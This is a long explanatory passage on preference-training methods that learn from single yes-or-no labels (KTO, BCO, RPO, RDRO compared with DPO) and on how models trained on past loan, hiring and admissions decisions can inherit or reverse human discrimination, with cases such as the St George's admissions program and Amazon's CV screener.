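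In another test, which resembles a lopsided archive, the researchers randomly discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and set λ_D to 13.33. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full dataset. This was a weak comparison, though, because they had found that preference training added almost nothing to SFT for models of that size. The examples were also discarded at random, whereas a lender's approvals are missing because its officers chose whom to refuse.

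Before designing KTO, the team tried a cruder method. They ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF, on recorded responses instead of new ones. They replaced the reward model's scores with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, a Llama with 30 billion parameters, where it did significantly worse. The method was also unstable and sensitive to its settings. Still, the result is good evidence for learning from single labels, because it suggests that a yes or no carries much of the information a model needs from preference data.

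Whether single labels are better than pairs is less clear. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's S-shaped value function with the logarithmic form that DPO uses, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. Most of KTO's lead over DPO on that test therefore came from the shape of the loss rather than the format of the data.

### Examples that look mislabelled

The shape of the loss matters because it determines which examples the model learns from. The size of KTO's update for one example is proportional to

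λ · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)), where z = r − z0

The product of the two σ terms is largest, at 0.25, when βz is 0. It drops to about 0.045 at ±3 and 0.007 at ±5. In general, the update goes to zero as the log-ratio goes to plus or minus infinity (Ethayarajh et al., Proposition 4.1).

KTO therefore skips examples that are already very easy for the model and those that strongly contradict what it has learned, whereas DPO gives contradictions the most weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's behaviour a possible advantage because human feedback is noisy, and a response labelled good but with a very low log-ratio may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that some examples are hard to learn but correct, and that skipping them can lead the model to learn too simple a pattern. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data if this happens.

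This property would be useful for an archive, because a lender would want the model to skip records such as a loan officer's baseless refusal of a strong applicant. But the filter needs large log-ratios, and one-word answers rarely produce them. If the reference model approves a file half the time, the log-ratio of "Approve" can't exceed 0.69, even if the policy gives it a probability of 1. With β = 0.1 and z0 at zero, the product of the σ terms then stays at almost exactly 0.25. A refusal would still barely move a model that gives "Approve" a 99% probability, because probabilities change slowly near 1. But that protection disappears if the script also adds "Reject", marked true, for the same file.

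The filter could work on longer texts, such as an archive of credit memos that a supervisor signed or sent back. If every token of a 200-token memo has become 20% more probable, the log-ratio is about 36 and the product falls to 0.025, a tenth of its maximum.

Even then, it can only catch labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. An officer's one-off unfair decision looks wrong against the other records. But if the officers were generally harsher on group B, their refusals are the pattern, and the records that look mislabelled may be the few approvals of group B applicants by a fairer colleague. KTO also favours the majority label where labels conflict.

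### A classifier that approximates DPO

KTO borrowed its loss from psychology, which left open how it relates to DPO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the mathematics instead. They train the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones, using DPO's implicit reward r̂ = β log(π / π_ref) as the classifier's score. The loss is the standard one for yes-or-no classification, binary cross-entropy:

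−log σ(r̂) for a good response

−log σ(−r̂) for a bad response

The main theorem is that the sum of these losses for a good and a bad response is always greater than the DPO loss for the same two responses as a pair. The proof takes two lines. Write g for the good response's implicit reward and b for the bad one's. The DPO loss is

−log σ(g − b) = log(1 + e^(b − g))

and the two classification losses add up to

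log((1 + e^(−g)) · (1 + e^b)) = log(1 + e^(b − g) + e^(−g) + e^b)

The second expression has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so the classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the classification loss therefore lowers the upper limit on the DPO loss, even if training never compares two responses directly.

A bound is useful only if it is reasonably tight, and this one can be very loose. If g is 5 and b is 3, the DPO loss is only 0.13, because the good response scores two points higher. The classification loss is 3.06, because it heavily penalizes a score of 3 for a bad response. Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a constant δ from both rewards. This doesn't change the difference that DPO depends on, and the bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. With δ = 4, the classification loss in the example falls to 0.63.

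Because unpaired data doesn't match each good example with a bad one, BCO uses the midpoint between the average reward of all good examples and the average reward of all bad ones, and updates it during training.

#### Approved and refused cases from different populations

The theorem also assumes that good and bad responses answer the same prompts. In an archive they don't, because approved applications are stronger on the whole than refused ones. The first version of the BCO paper included a correction for this, which the 2025 revision dropped. In the correction, a separate classifier uses only the prompt to estimate the probability s that it came from the good examples. Training then multiplies the loss for each bad example by the density ratio s / (1 − s), so bad examples count for more when their prompts resemble those of the good examples.

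This correction is sensible when the responses vary, as they do for a chatbot or an archive of credit memos. It fails if every response is "Approve", because the only signal is then in the differences between prompts, which the correction removes. Suppose officers approved 80 of 100 similar files. The classifier gives these files an s of 0.8, so each of the 20 refusals gets a weight of 4, and together they count for as much as the 80 approvals. For another type of file, with 30 approvals and 70 refusals, the weights reduce the refusals' total to 30, which again matches the approvals. Every type of file ends up evenly balanced, so the model can't learn which types the officers tended to approve.

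#### How BCO compares with KTO

Supporters of single labels disagree about how to treat contradictory examples. For a good response, BCO's update is proportional to σ(−r̂) when δ is zero, so it stays large when the model's reward for the response, r̂, is low. Jung and colleagues present this as an advantage over KTO and recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all training examples equitably. On a loan archive, BCO would keep learning from a sound approval of someone with an unusual income, which KTO might skip, but also from baseless refusals.

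Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO's reference point. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, z0 fell to zero early in training and stayed there. They attribute this to a limit in KTO that prevents z0 from going below zero, even though the average implicit reward has to become negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. The limit keeps the policy too close to where it started. In their measurements, BCO moved the policy about as far from the reference model as DPO did, while KTO moved it much less.

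The tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness. A score of 4 counted as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, which gave 14,442 individually labeled examples, about 39% of them thumbs-up. DPO was trained on the same responses, arranged in pairs. The table gives scores on two chatbot benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
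|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

On AlpacaEval, KTO improved the Llama model by 2.5 points, DPO by 5.1 and BCO by 7.7. None of the three improved the Qwen model on that benchmark. BCO's lead on Arena-Hard is at most suggestive, because the scores there have margins of error of about two points.

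BCO may have done well on HelpSteer2 partly because of the labels. If one response scores 3 and the other 2, DPO treats the first as a good example, while the single-label version marks both as bad. A yes-or-no label can record whether a response meets an absolute standard, which a comparison can't do, and many institutional decisions also apply an absolute standard.

### Later methods and the 2026 comparisons

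Faye and colleagues proposed another single-label method in 2025, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO). It returns to the formula behind DPO, in which the best policy satisfies

log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

where r(x, y) is now the recorded reward. Instead of cancelling Z(x) with pairs, RPO estimates it by adding up π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β) over all the recorded responses to the same prompt, then trains the policy to match the right-hand side as closely as possible.

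The researchers tested RPO on Flan-T5, a family of small, rather old models, using UltraFeedback's graded scores as rewards. With Mistral as the judge, RPO's answers beat KTO's 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the size of the Flan-T5 model. With Llama as the judge, the range was 61% to 72%.

However, RPO cannot learn from an archive with one decision per file. If a prompt has only one recorded response, the estimate of Z(x) contains only that response, and the reward cancels out of the target. Training then pushes the model to give the recorded response a probability of 1, whether its label was good or bad. Faye and colleagues warn that the estimate gets worse when a prompt has few varied responses, and a loan archive is the extreme case because each prompt has only one.

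*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison less favorable to KTO and introduces a method called RDRO. RDRO treats the reference model's output as a mixture of good and bad responses, where α is the proportion that are good. A good response is then at most 1/α times as probable under the ideal policy as under the reference model, and training stops raising a response's probability at that limit. If 39% of responses are good, the limit is about 2.6 times.

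The comparison of the methods on AlpacaEval used one dataset with a single response per prompt and another with both a good and a bad response per prompt.

| Data and method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One response per prompt, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Both responses, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
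| Both responses, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Both responses as pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

DPO beat KTO on three of the four models. The choice of single-label method mattered most when each prompt had only one response, as in an archive. In that setting, KTO did badly on the largest model. With RDRO, single labels can still compete with pairs, at least on the Llama models.

A low learning rate may have hurt KTO's results in these comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate, the size of each training step, of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Takahashi and colleagues used a tenth of that, as did Jung and colleagues for the scores in their table. But the original KTO experiments also used the lower rate and found KTO competitive, so the learning rate is unlikely to fully explain KTO's results here.

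RDRO is also difficult to apply to decisions because it assumes that the share of good responses, α, is the same for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues note that their datasets may violate this assumption and that the method works well anyway. A loan archive would violate it much more severely, since the chance of approval differs from one file to the next and the lender wants the model to learn those differences.

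Computer code suits single labels better, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares KTO with DPO on programs labelled this way. In one set of results, the two methods differed by at most about 0.012 on each of seven scores, with KTO ahead on five. KTO could also use passing programs that had no failing counterpart. These result labels are unusually clean because a developer can run every program, including those that look hopeless, so the labels are not selective.

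*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) builds on this line of work, using single labels to fit a model to one person's preferences.

### Labels on text and labels on people

None of these experiments trained a model on decisions about people. The labels marked whether an answer was helpful or a program worked, and the benchmarks measured whether the trained model wrote better text. Even the evidence about real yes-or-no feedback is limited. Jung and colleagues name the lack of a benchmark with genuine binary labels as their main limitation, and HelpSteer2's thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels were converted from ratings.

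The difference matters because a model gets better at its job when it learns to write answers people like, but predicting refusals well does not by itself make a model better at lending.

Supporters of these methods can reply that the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject. BCO's theorem holds for any prompts, responses and labels, and a firm that can say which outputs it wants can train a model to produce more of them. The firm could also choose what the label records, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or how experienced staff marked a credit memo. Either way, it wouldn't need to invent a losing response to pair with each real one.

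Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that biases in feedback can pass into models trained with KTO, especially if developers don't adjust for who gave the feedback. They also argue that cheap labels could help with fairness, because developers can more easily collect feedback from groups that existing datasets neglect and can train different models for different users.

This is a good reason to collect new feedback as single labels, but a weaker reason to train on old decisions, because more files from the same officers would not remove label bias.

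## The case that past decisions pass on past discrimination

Critics of training on old decisions accept that the methods work, but object that a model which accurately predicts a biased official's decisions will share the official's bias, and that better training only makes it reproduce that bias more closely. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, make this argument about American employment law. They argue that a program can pick up discrimination from past decision-makers without anyone intending it, and that there is frequently no obvious way to remove it from the old data.

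In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the example of an employer that has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A program trained on those rejections may learn to turn down women and Black applicants, because it treats the employer's past decisions as correct judgments of who is good at the job. Barocas and Selbst also said that data could help reduce discrimination by giving employers a firmer basis for decisions than intuition, but they thought it naive to expect this to happen automatically.

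### A program that copied an admissions panel

The clearest documented case predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wanted to save staff the work of reading every application and to make screening more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors chose candidates and wrote a program to mimic them. In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors screen applications, and their decisions matched 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants.

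Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but he adjusted them until their results matched the panel's. Training on decision labels does the same thing automatically. The application form did not ask about race. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an article in the British Medical Journal, explains that the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office where an administrator was entering applications. He asked the administrator to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, good enough for an interview. When the administrator changed the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference matches IEEE Spectrum's figures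 of 15 points for a non-European name and three, on average, for being a woman.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview only because of their sex or racial origin. *St. George's Medical School* (1988), from Hansard, the official British parliamentary record, confirms that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

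The fault lay in the decision label, because the panel that made the decisions discriminated. The 1988 article stresses that the program reproduced those decisions without introducing new bias.

The school's test of the program could not have detected this discrimination. If the number of interviews was fixed, 60 wrongful refusals meant 60 interviews for other people, so discrimination affected 120 of the 2,000 decisions. A program that copied everything about the panel except its discrimination would still have agreed with it 94% of the time, which is within the range Franglen reported for the actual program. Cheng and colleagues' test of the mortgage model has the same weakness, because it also measured agreement with past decisions, in this case those of lenders.

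Past bias may also affect legal tests. Under US law, an employer can defend a hiring practice that disadvantages a group by showing that it predicts job performance. But in an example from Barocas and Selbst's testimony, supervisors have underrated disabled employees, so a model that repeats those ratings will appear to predict performance well.

Automation did make the discrimination at St George's easier to demonstrate. Collier could change two fields and watch the score move, but nobody could rerun the human panel with a different applicant. The school also admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools, with non-European names making up about 12% of its students, compared with 5% at Westminster. Other schools may therefore have discriminated more without leaving such clear evidence. Still, the evidence helped only once someone acted on it. Collier writes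 that a senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong, and that when the administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

### Deleting the group column

According to *The Price of Diversity* (Bandi and Bertsimas, 2021), removing race and sex from the files before training is a largely ineffective precaution, because other details are correlated with race and sex.

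A model trained on the decisions of the lender that approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B can reproduce part of that gap from applicants' addresses alone. Suppose 80% of group A's applicants live in the north of a city and 80% of group B's live in the south. The officers then approved 56% of northern applicants and 44% of southern ones. A model that sees only the address will learn those two rates, and on average it will give group A a 53.6% chance of approval and group B a 46.4% chance. Deleting the group column has cut the gap from 20 points to about 7. If the address matched the group for 95% of applicants, the gap would be about 16 points. Real applications contain many partial clues to an applicant's group, and a model can combine them.

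Amazon's attempt to automate CV screening shows how small the clues to an applicant's gender can be. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. The system gave applicants between one and five stars. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

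Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

The Amazon case is good evidence about clues to gender but weaker evidence about biased labels. Dastin describes the training data as ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men, but doesn't specify which outcome the models learned to predict. If they learned from Amazon's hiring choices, the decision labels caused the problem. If they mainly learned what a typical past applicant looked like, the shortage of women among applicants could explain the result without any biased label. The data had other problems, and the models often recommended unqualified people.

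Some details that indicate a person's protected group are also useful for prediction. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would leave. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can indicate race, so Evolv stopped using it, though other companies did not. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how relevant a detail must be to justify using it when it is closely tied to a protected group.

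### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose the loan officers score applications out of 100 and approve those with at least 60, but take five points off everyone in group B. The penalty changes the decision only for group B applicants who deserved at least 60 but less than 65. Because the archive keeps only the decisions, a group B applicant who deserved 64 and one who deserved 20 are both recorded simply as rejected.

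A developer with the original scores could compare similar applicants and measure the penalty. With only the decisions, the developer has to guess which files were borderline and then look for a lower approval rate among them. Collier could see a score. If his test applicant had been strong enough for both versions to earn an interview, a program that displayed only "yes" or "no" would have given the same answer twice, even though it had added 18 points to one of them.

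An approve-or-reject record also leaves out the loan officer's reason. If the files included reasons, a lender could discard refusals based on a rule it had since abandoned. Refusals based on prejudice would be harder to remove this way, since few officers would write that reason down.

Suresh and Guttag treat oversimplified labels as a source of measurement bias. A university that wants to predict which students will succeed may use average grades as the label, which misses other kinds of success that are more common among some groups of students. They add that random errors in a label average out in a large archive, but errors that affect one group more than others do not.

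### How pairing sharpens a gap

Some conversions of an archive pair an approved applicant with a refused one, and this makes the difference between groups more pronounced before training starts. Pick one applicant at random from each of the lender's two groups. The chance that the officers approved the one from group A and refused the one from group B is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the other 48% of cases both applicants got the same decision, so they can't form a pair. Group A's applicant is therefore the chosen one in

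0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%

of the pairs that cross groups. If the ties had stayed in the data and counted as half a win for each side, the figure would have been 60%.

The effect grows quickly as approval rates diverge:

| Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Cross-group pairs that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 69% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% |
| 80% | 20% | 94% |
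| 3% | 2% | 60% |

The last row is closer to hiring, where most applicants are rejected. A one-percentage-point difference in approval rates, which is easy to overlook in the records, produces the same imbalance among pairs there as a ten-point difference near the middle of the scale.

Pairing also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. The lender's 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals can form a million pairs, but all of them come from the same 2,000 decisions. In 360,000 of these pairs, the approved applicant is from group A and the refused applicant is from group B, while the reverse is true in 160,000.

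Pairing doesn't change the underlying bias, though. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the cross-group pairs would put group A about 0.81 points ahead, the same gap as when it is fitted to single decisions. Pairing does give the model a clearer majority to learn from, but this doesn't establish whether training then widens the gap.

The arithmetic also doesn't depend on where the gap came from. Bandi and Bertsimas point out that unequal approval rates alone are not evidence of bias, since the groups may differ in relevant ways. In the lender's case they don't, because equal shares of both groups would have repaid, but a real lender could not see that in its archive.

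### When more information makes predictions worse

Giving a model more information about each applicant can worsen the effect of biased labels rather than dilute it. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that when the label is biased, an extra feature can improve a model's predictions of the label while making its predictions of the truth worse.

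Suppose half the applicants in each of the lender's two groups would repay, and a model is scored by its average squared error. A model with no information about applicants predicts 0.5 for everyone, and its error is 0.25 whether the target is approval or repayment. A model that is given each applicant's group predicts 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Its error on repayments rises to 0.26, but its error on approvals falls to 0.24, so a developer who can check it only against the lender's past decisions would see an improvement.

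The general result compares a full model, which uses the extra feature, with a simple model that leaves it out. Both predict the label as well as their features allow. The error on the truth then changes by

(improvement in predicting the label) − 2 × (average covariance between the full model's prediction and the truth, among people who are alike on the other features)

The first term is never negative, so the extra feature raises the error unless it also moves predictions towards the truth by enough to compensate. In the lender's case, group membership is unrelated to repayment, so the covariance is zero. The first term is 0.01, so the error rises by 0.01.

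A simpler rule applies when the extra feature has a linear effect on the prediction. Developers should leave the feature out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it has no correlation with the truth or is correlated with the truth in one direction and with the label in the other.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain how policing can produce opposite correlations. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, the same person is less likely to offend in future, yet may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will then wrongly rate this person as the higher risk if someone uses it to predict crime.

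They tested this with records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the full model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows how many offences went undetected, the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it varied with neighbourhood. The simple model predicted the simulated offences better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people. The full model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The experiment therefore can't settle whether courts should ignore neighbourhood, because the answer depends on how actual reoffending varies with neighbourhood, which arrest records don't show.

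#### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Their second test, which had a measure of the truth to check against, used data from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Obermeyer and colleagues investigated software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software based each patient's risk score on how much their treatment was predicted to cost. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

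Cost is a result label, unlike the verdicts of the St George's panel. It recorded spending accurately but was a biased measure of need. A lender that uses results instead of its officers' decisions as labels could make a similar mistake, for instance by using the profit from each loan to measure the borrower's reliability.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept cost as the label and changed only the model's inputs. The full model had 150 predictors, including sex, race, age and past medical spending. The simple model had 128, all about the patient's current health. The researchers checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the number of places in the care programme, the simple model selected more of these high-needs patients, and more Black patients, than the full model did. To protect privacy, the public dataset contains artificial values generated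 to resemble the originals, but the comparison is still more direct than one that depends on simulated crimes.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model more information generally helps if the label differs from the truth only by random noise. The danger comes from features that are weakly related to the truth but strongly related to how the label was produced. A language model that reads an entire loan file, including the applicant's address and the wording of the covering letter, has access to many such features.

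### Refusals that nobody can check

Because of selective labels, a lender finds out which approvals were mistakes but not which refusals were. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model on the results of its own approvals, which researchers call the bank loan problem. In the paper's version, the lender gains one unit when a borrower repays, loses one when a borrower defaults, and gets zero when it refuses a loan. It should therefore lend to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying.

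Suppose a certain type of applicant repays 70% of the time, and the lender tries three loans. The chance that at least two of the borrowers default is 22%. If that happens, the lender estimates a repayment rate of one-third or less and stops lending to people of that type, so it never sees the results that could correct its estimate. But if another type repays only 30% of the time and does well in the first three loans, the lender keeps lending, and the defaults soon lower its estimate.

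Bad luck starts the loop in this example, but prejudice can start it just as easily. If officers refused almost everyone from group B, the lender has few of that group's repayments to learn from, and a model that inherits a low estimate of the group's repayment rate will refuse the people who could have raised it. Gal and colleagues point out that the training data then become less and less representative of the people who apply.

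In a test on a public dataset of census records, about 24% of people counted as good applicants. A model that learned only from its own approvals found 59% of the good applicants, and 78% of the people it approved were good. A second model, trained to ignore whatever distinguished approved cases from applicants in general, found 83% of the good applicants, but only 31% of the people it approved were good.

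The second model did this mostly by approving far more people, 66% of applicants compared with 18%. Approving 66% at random would have found 66% of the good applicants, and 24% of those approved would have been good, so the model was only slightly better than chance. If each good loan gains one unit and each bad loan loses one, the first model would gain roughly 10 units for every 100 applicants and the second would lose about 25. Gal and colleagues therefore use the second model only to choose applicants for a more generous second assessment. This combination lost less through wrong decisions than the other methods they tested on three datasets. A lender can discover some of its wrongful refusals this way, but it has to risk money on people its ordinary model would reject.

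Training on decision labels makes the feedback loop worse than in the bank loan problem, where refused applicants are only missing from the training data. If a lender trains a model on both approvals and refusals, then adds the model's decisions to the training data, each refusal becomes another example of someone to refuse. Bandi and Bertsimas warn that models trained on a mixture of human and model decisions can become increasingly biased in this way.

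Human loan officers disagree with one another, so a lenient officer sometimes approves an applicant whom most colleagues would have refused. If that applicant repays the loan, the lender has evidence against its usual practice. A single model that applies the same rule to everyone removes this source of evidence along with the inconsistency that Franglen wanted to eliminate at St George's.

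## The case that biased records need not give a biased model

Some economists think the phrase "bias in, bias out" is too simple. Prejudice can distort the labels in a dataset, or it can affect only whose results the dataset contains, and these have different effects on a model. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that in the second case, under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the decision-makers were against a group, the better a model trained on the results of their decisions treats that group. They call this bias reversal.

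### An officer who knows more than the file

Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches for contraband, but they show that the reasoning also applies to lending, hiring and college admissions. For a lender, the reasoning starts from selective labels, meaning that only approved applicants have repayment records.

The officers in the model are what economists call taste-based discriminators. They judge every applicant's chance of repaying correctly, but they demand a higher chance from group B, as if lending to its members carried an extra cost. They also know something useful that the files leave out, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. Their rule is to approve an applicant if

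chance of repaying ≥ c + t

where c is the ordinary bar and t is the extra amount they demand from group B. For group A, t is zero. A larger t means more prejudice.

Suppose many applicants in both groups have identical files. The officers can tell from interviews that, in each group, a quarter of these applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, a quarter 70%, a quarter 50% and a quarter 30%, so the average is 60%. The officers approve anyone in group A with a chance of at least 50%, which is the top three quarters, and 70% of those borrowers repay. If they require at least 60% from group B, only the top two quarters get loans, and 80% of them repay.

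A model trained on the files and the approved borrowers' repayments, but not the interviews, will predict a 70% chance of repayment for group A and 80% for group B, so it favours group B, which the officers treated worse.

The general proof (Theorem 1) takes only a few steps:

1. Take all the applicants from one group with the same file. Let m be their average chance of repaying, and let u be the amount by which the officer's private information raises or lowers one applicant's chance. That applicant's chance is m + u.
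2. The officer approves the applicant if m + u ≥ c + t, which is the same as u ≥ c + t − m.
3. A model trained on the approved borrowers' repayments therefore predicts m plus the average u among applicants whose u is at least c + t − m.
4. Raising t removes the applicants with the lowest u from that average, so the average can only rise or stay the same. Prejudice doesn't change m, so the prediction for group B can only rise or stay the same too.
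5. For group A, t is always zero, so its prediction doesn't change.

Prejudice in police searches adds people to the data instead of removing them, but the result is the same. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband on a smaller share of them, so a model trained on those searches rates Black pedestrians as less risky.

Bias reversal doesn't make the model accurate. In the lending example, the true figure is 60% for both groups, and the prediction for group B rises further above it as the officers become more prejudiced. This error helps the people the officers disliked. The theorem guarantees only that more prejudice can't lower group B's prediction. Group B may still end up behind group A, since the groups may differ in other ways.

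### Three labels from one archive

Rambachan and Roth then change the label and get the opposite result. The table continues the example. The officers' bar for group B rises with each row, and group A's figures are always those in the first row.

| Officers' bar for group B | Repaid, among those approved | Approved, among all applicants | Approved and repaid, among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
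| 50%, the same as for group A | 70% | 75% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

A model trained on the officers' decisions learns the approval rate. Raising the bar for group B can only turn approvals into refusals, so the model's prediction for that group can only fall or stay the same. This result, Theorem 2, fits the phrase "bias in, bias out".

Theorem 3 covers a developer who wants to use repayments but counts refused applicants as people who didn't repay. Each extra refusal then replaces a real chance of repayment with a zero, so group B's prediction falls here too. If the lender approves anyone with a prediction of at least 50%, and the officers' bar for group B was 60%, the model will approve all of these files from group A and refuse all of them from group B.

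Theorem 2 applies to an archive that holds only approvals and refusals. The argument for bias reversal does not apply when a developer converts such an archive into training data for DPO, KTO or BCO, because all three use the officer's decision as the label. Nor does it apply to the mortgage model that Cheng and colleagues trained on lenders' approvals and denials.

To benefit from Theorem 1, the lender would need repayment records and would have to leave out everyone it refused, which means discarding 1,000 of the 2,000 applications in the archive. A developer might well prefer to keep those 1,000 as extra examples of "Reject", but the training set would then be the one in Theorem 3.

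### Where the reversal breaks down

The theorem depends on the officers' private information. If they knew nothing beyond the file, u would be zero for everyone, and the approved borrowers would repay at the true average rate however prejudiced the officers were. The model would then be right about both groups, provided the officers had approved some applicants with each kind of file. If they refused all of group B's applicants with a certain kind of file, the model would have no repayments to learn from for those applicants. The theorem excludes that case. It also ignores sampling error, which would matter to a lender whose officers approved only a few people from group B.

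Rambachan and Roth warn that their result may not hold if officers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. Suppose the officers can't learn anything from group B's interviews and approve its members at random. About 60% of the approved borrowers in group B will repay, compared with 70% in group A, so a model trained on repayments will score group B lower. The theorem also assumes that the label accurately measures the outcome, so it doesn't cover stand-ins such as treatment costs used to measure illness.

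The result still holds under fairly mild conditions if the officers make random mistakes. It also holds if the group column is removed, provided the model can infer each applicant's group from other details. The model needs those details here to recognise group B and favour it, whereas the usual worry is that they let a model discriminate against a group. If the model can only partly recognise the group, the effect can be in either direction.

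Rambachan and Roth checked their theorems with New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as private information and hid it from the model. They then simulated different amounts of prejudice by deleting the results of some searches, as if the police had never made them. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on what the remaining searches found put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more there. This shows that the result holds with ordinary statistical methods and real data. The test is weaker evidence about how police officers behave, because the researchers wrote the rule for which searches to keep.

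A firm that cares only about profit won't always want the reversal. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a model trained on accepted applicants' results earns the firm more than one trained on the decisions themselves when prejudice is low, but less when prejudice is high. The lending example suggests why. With a bar of 80% for group B, the model trained on results predicts that 90% of these applicants will repay, when only 60% will, and a lender that relies on this prediction will make a lot of bad loans.

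### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, gives a different reason for optimism, which is that people are erratic. He imagines a recruiter choosing between two types of candidate, here called insiders and outsiders. Outsiders are more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter prefers insiders. Now and then something irrelevant, such as the weather or a sports result, tips the choice the other way, so the recruiter picks the outsider a fraction q of the time, where q is less than half.

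In the firm's data, a candidate is a success if they got an interview and passed it, and a failure otherwise. If p₁ is the outsiders' chance of passing and p₀ the insiders', a model trained on these data gives outsiders a score of q · p₁ and insiders a score of (1 − q) · p₀. The model always picks the type with the higher score.

Suppose 60% of outsiders and 30% of insiders would pass. If the recruiter picks outsiders 40% of the time, outsiders score 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6) and insiders score 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3). The model always picks outsiders, and 60% of its choices pass, compared with 42% of the recruiter's. But if the recruiter picks outsiders only 20% of the time, the scores are 0.12 and 0.24. The model then excludes outsiders completely, where the prejudiced recruiter still picked some, and 30% of its choices pass, compared with 36% of the recruiter's.

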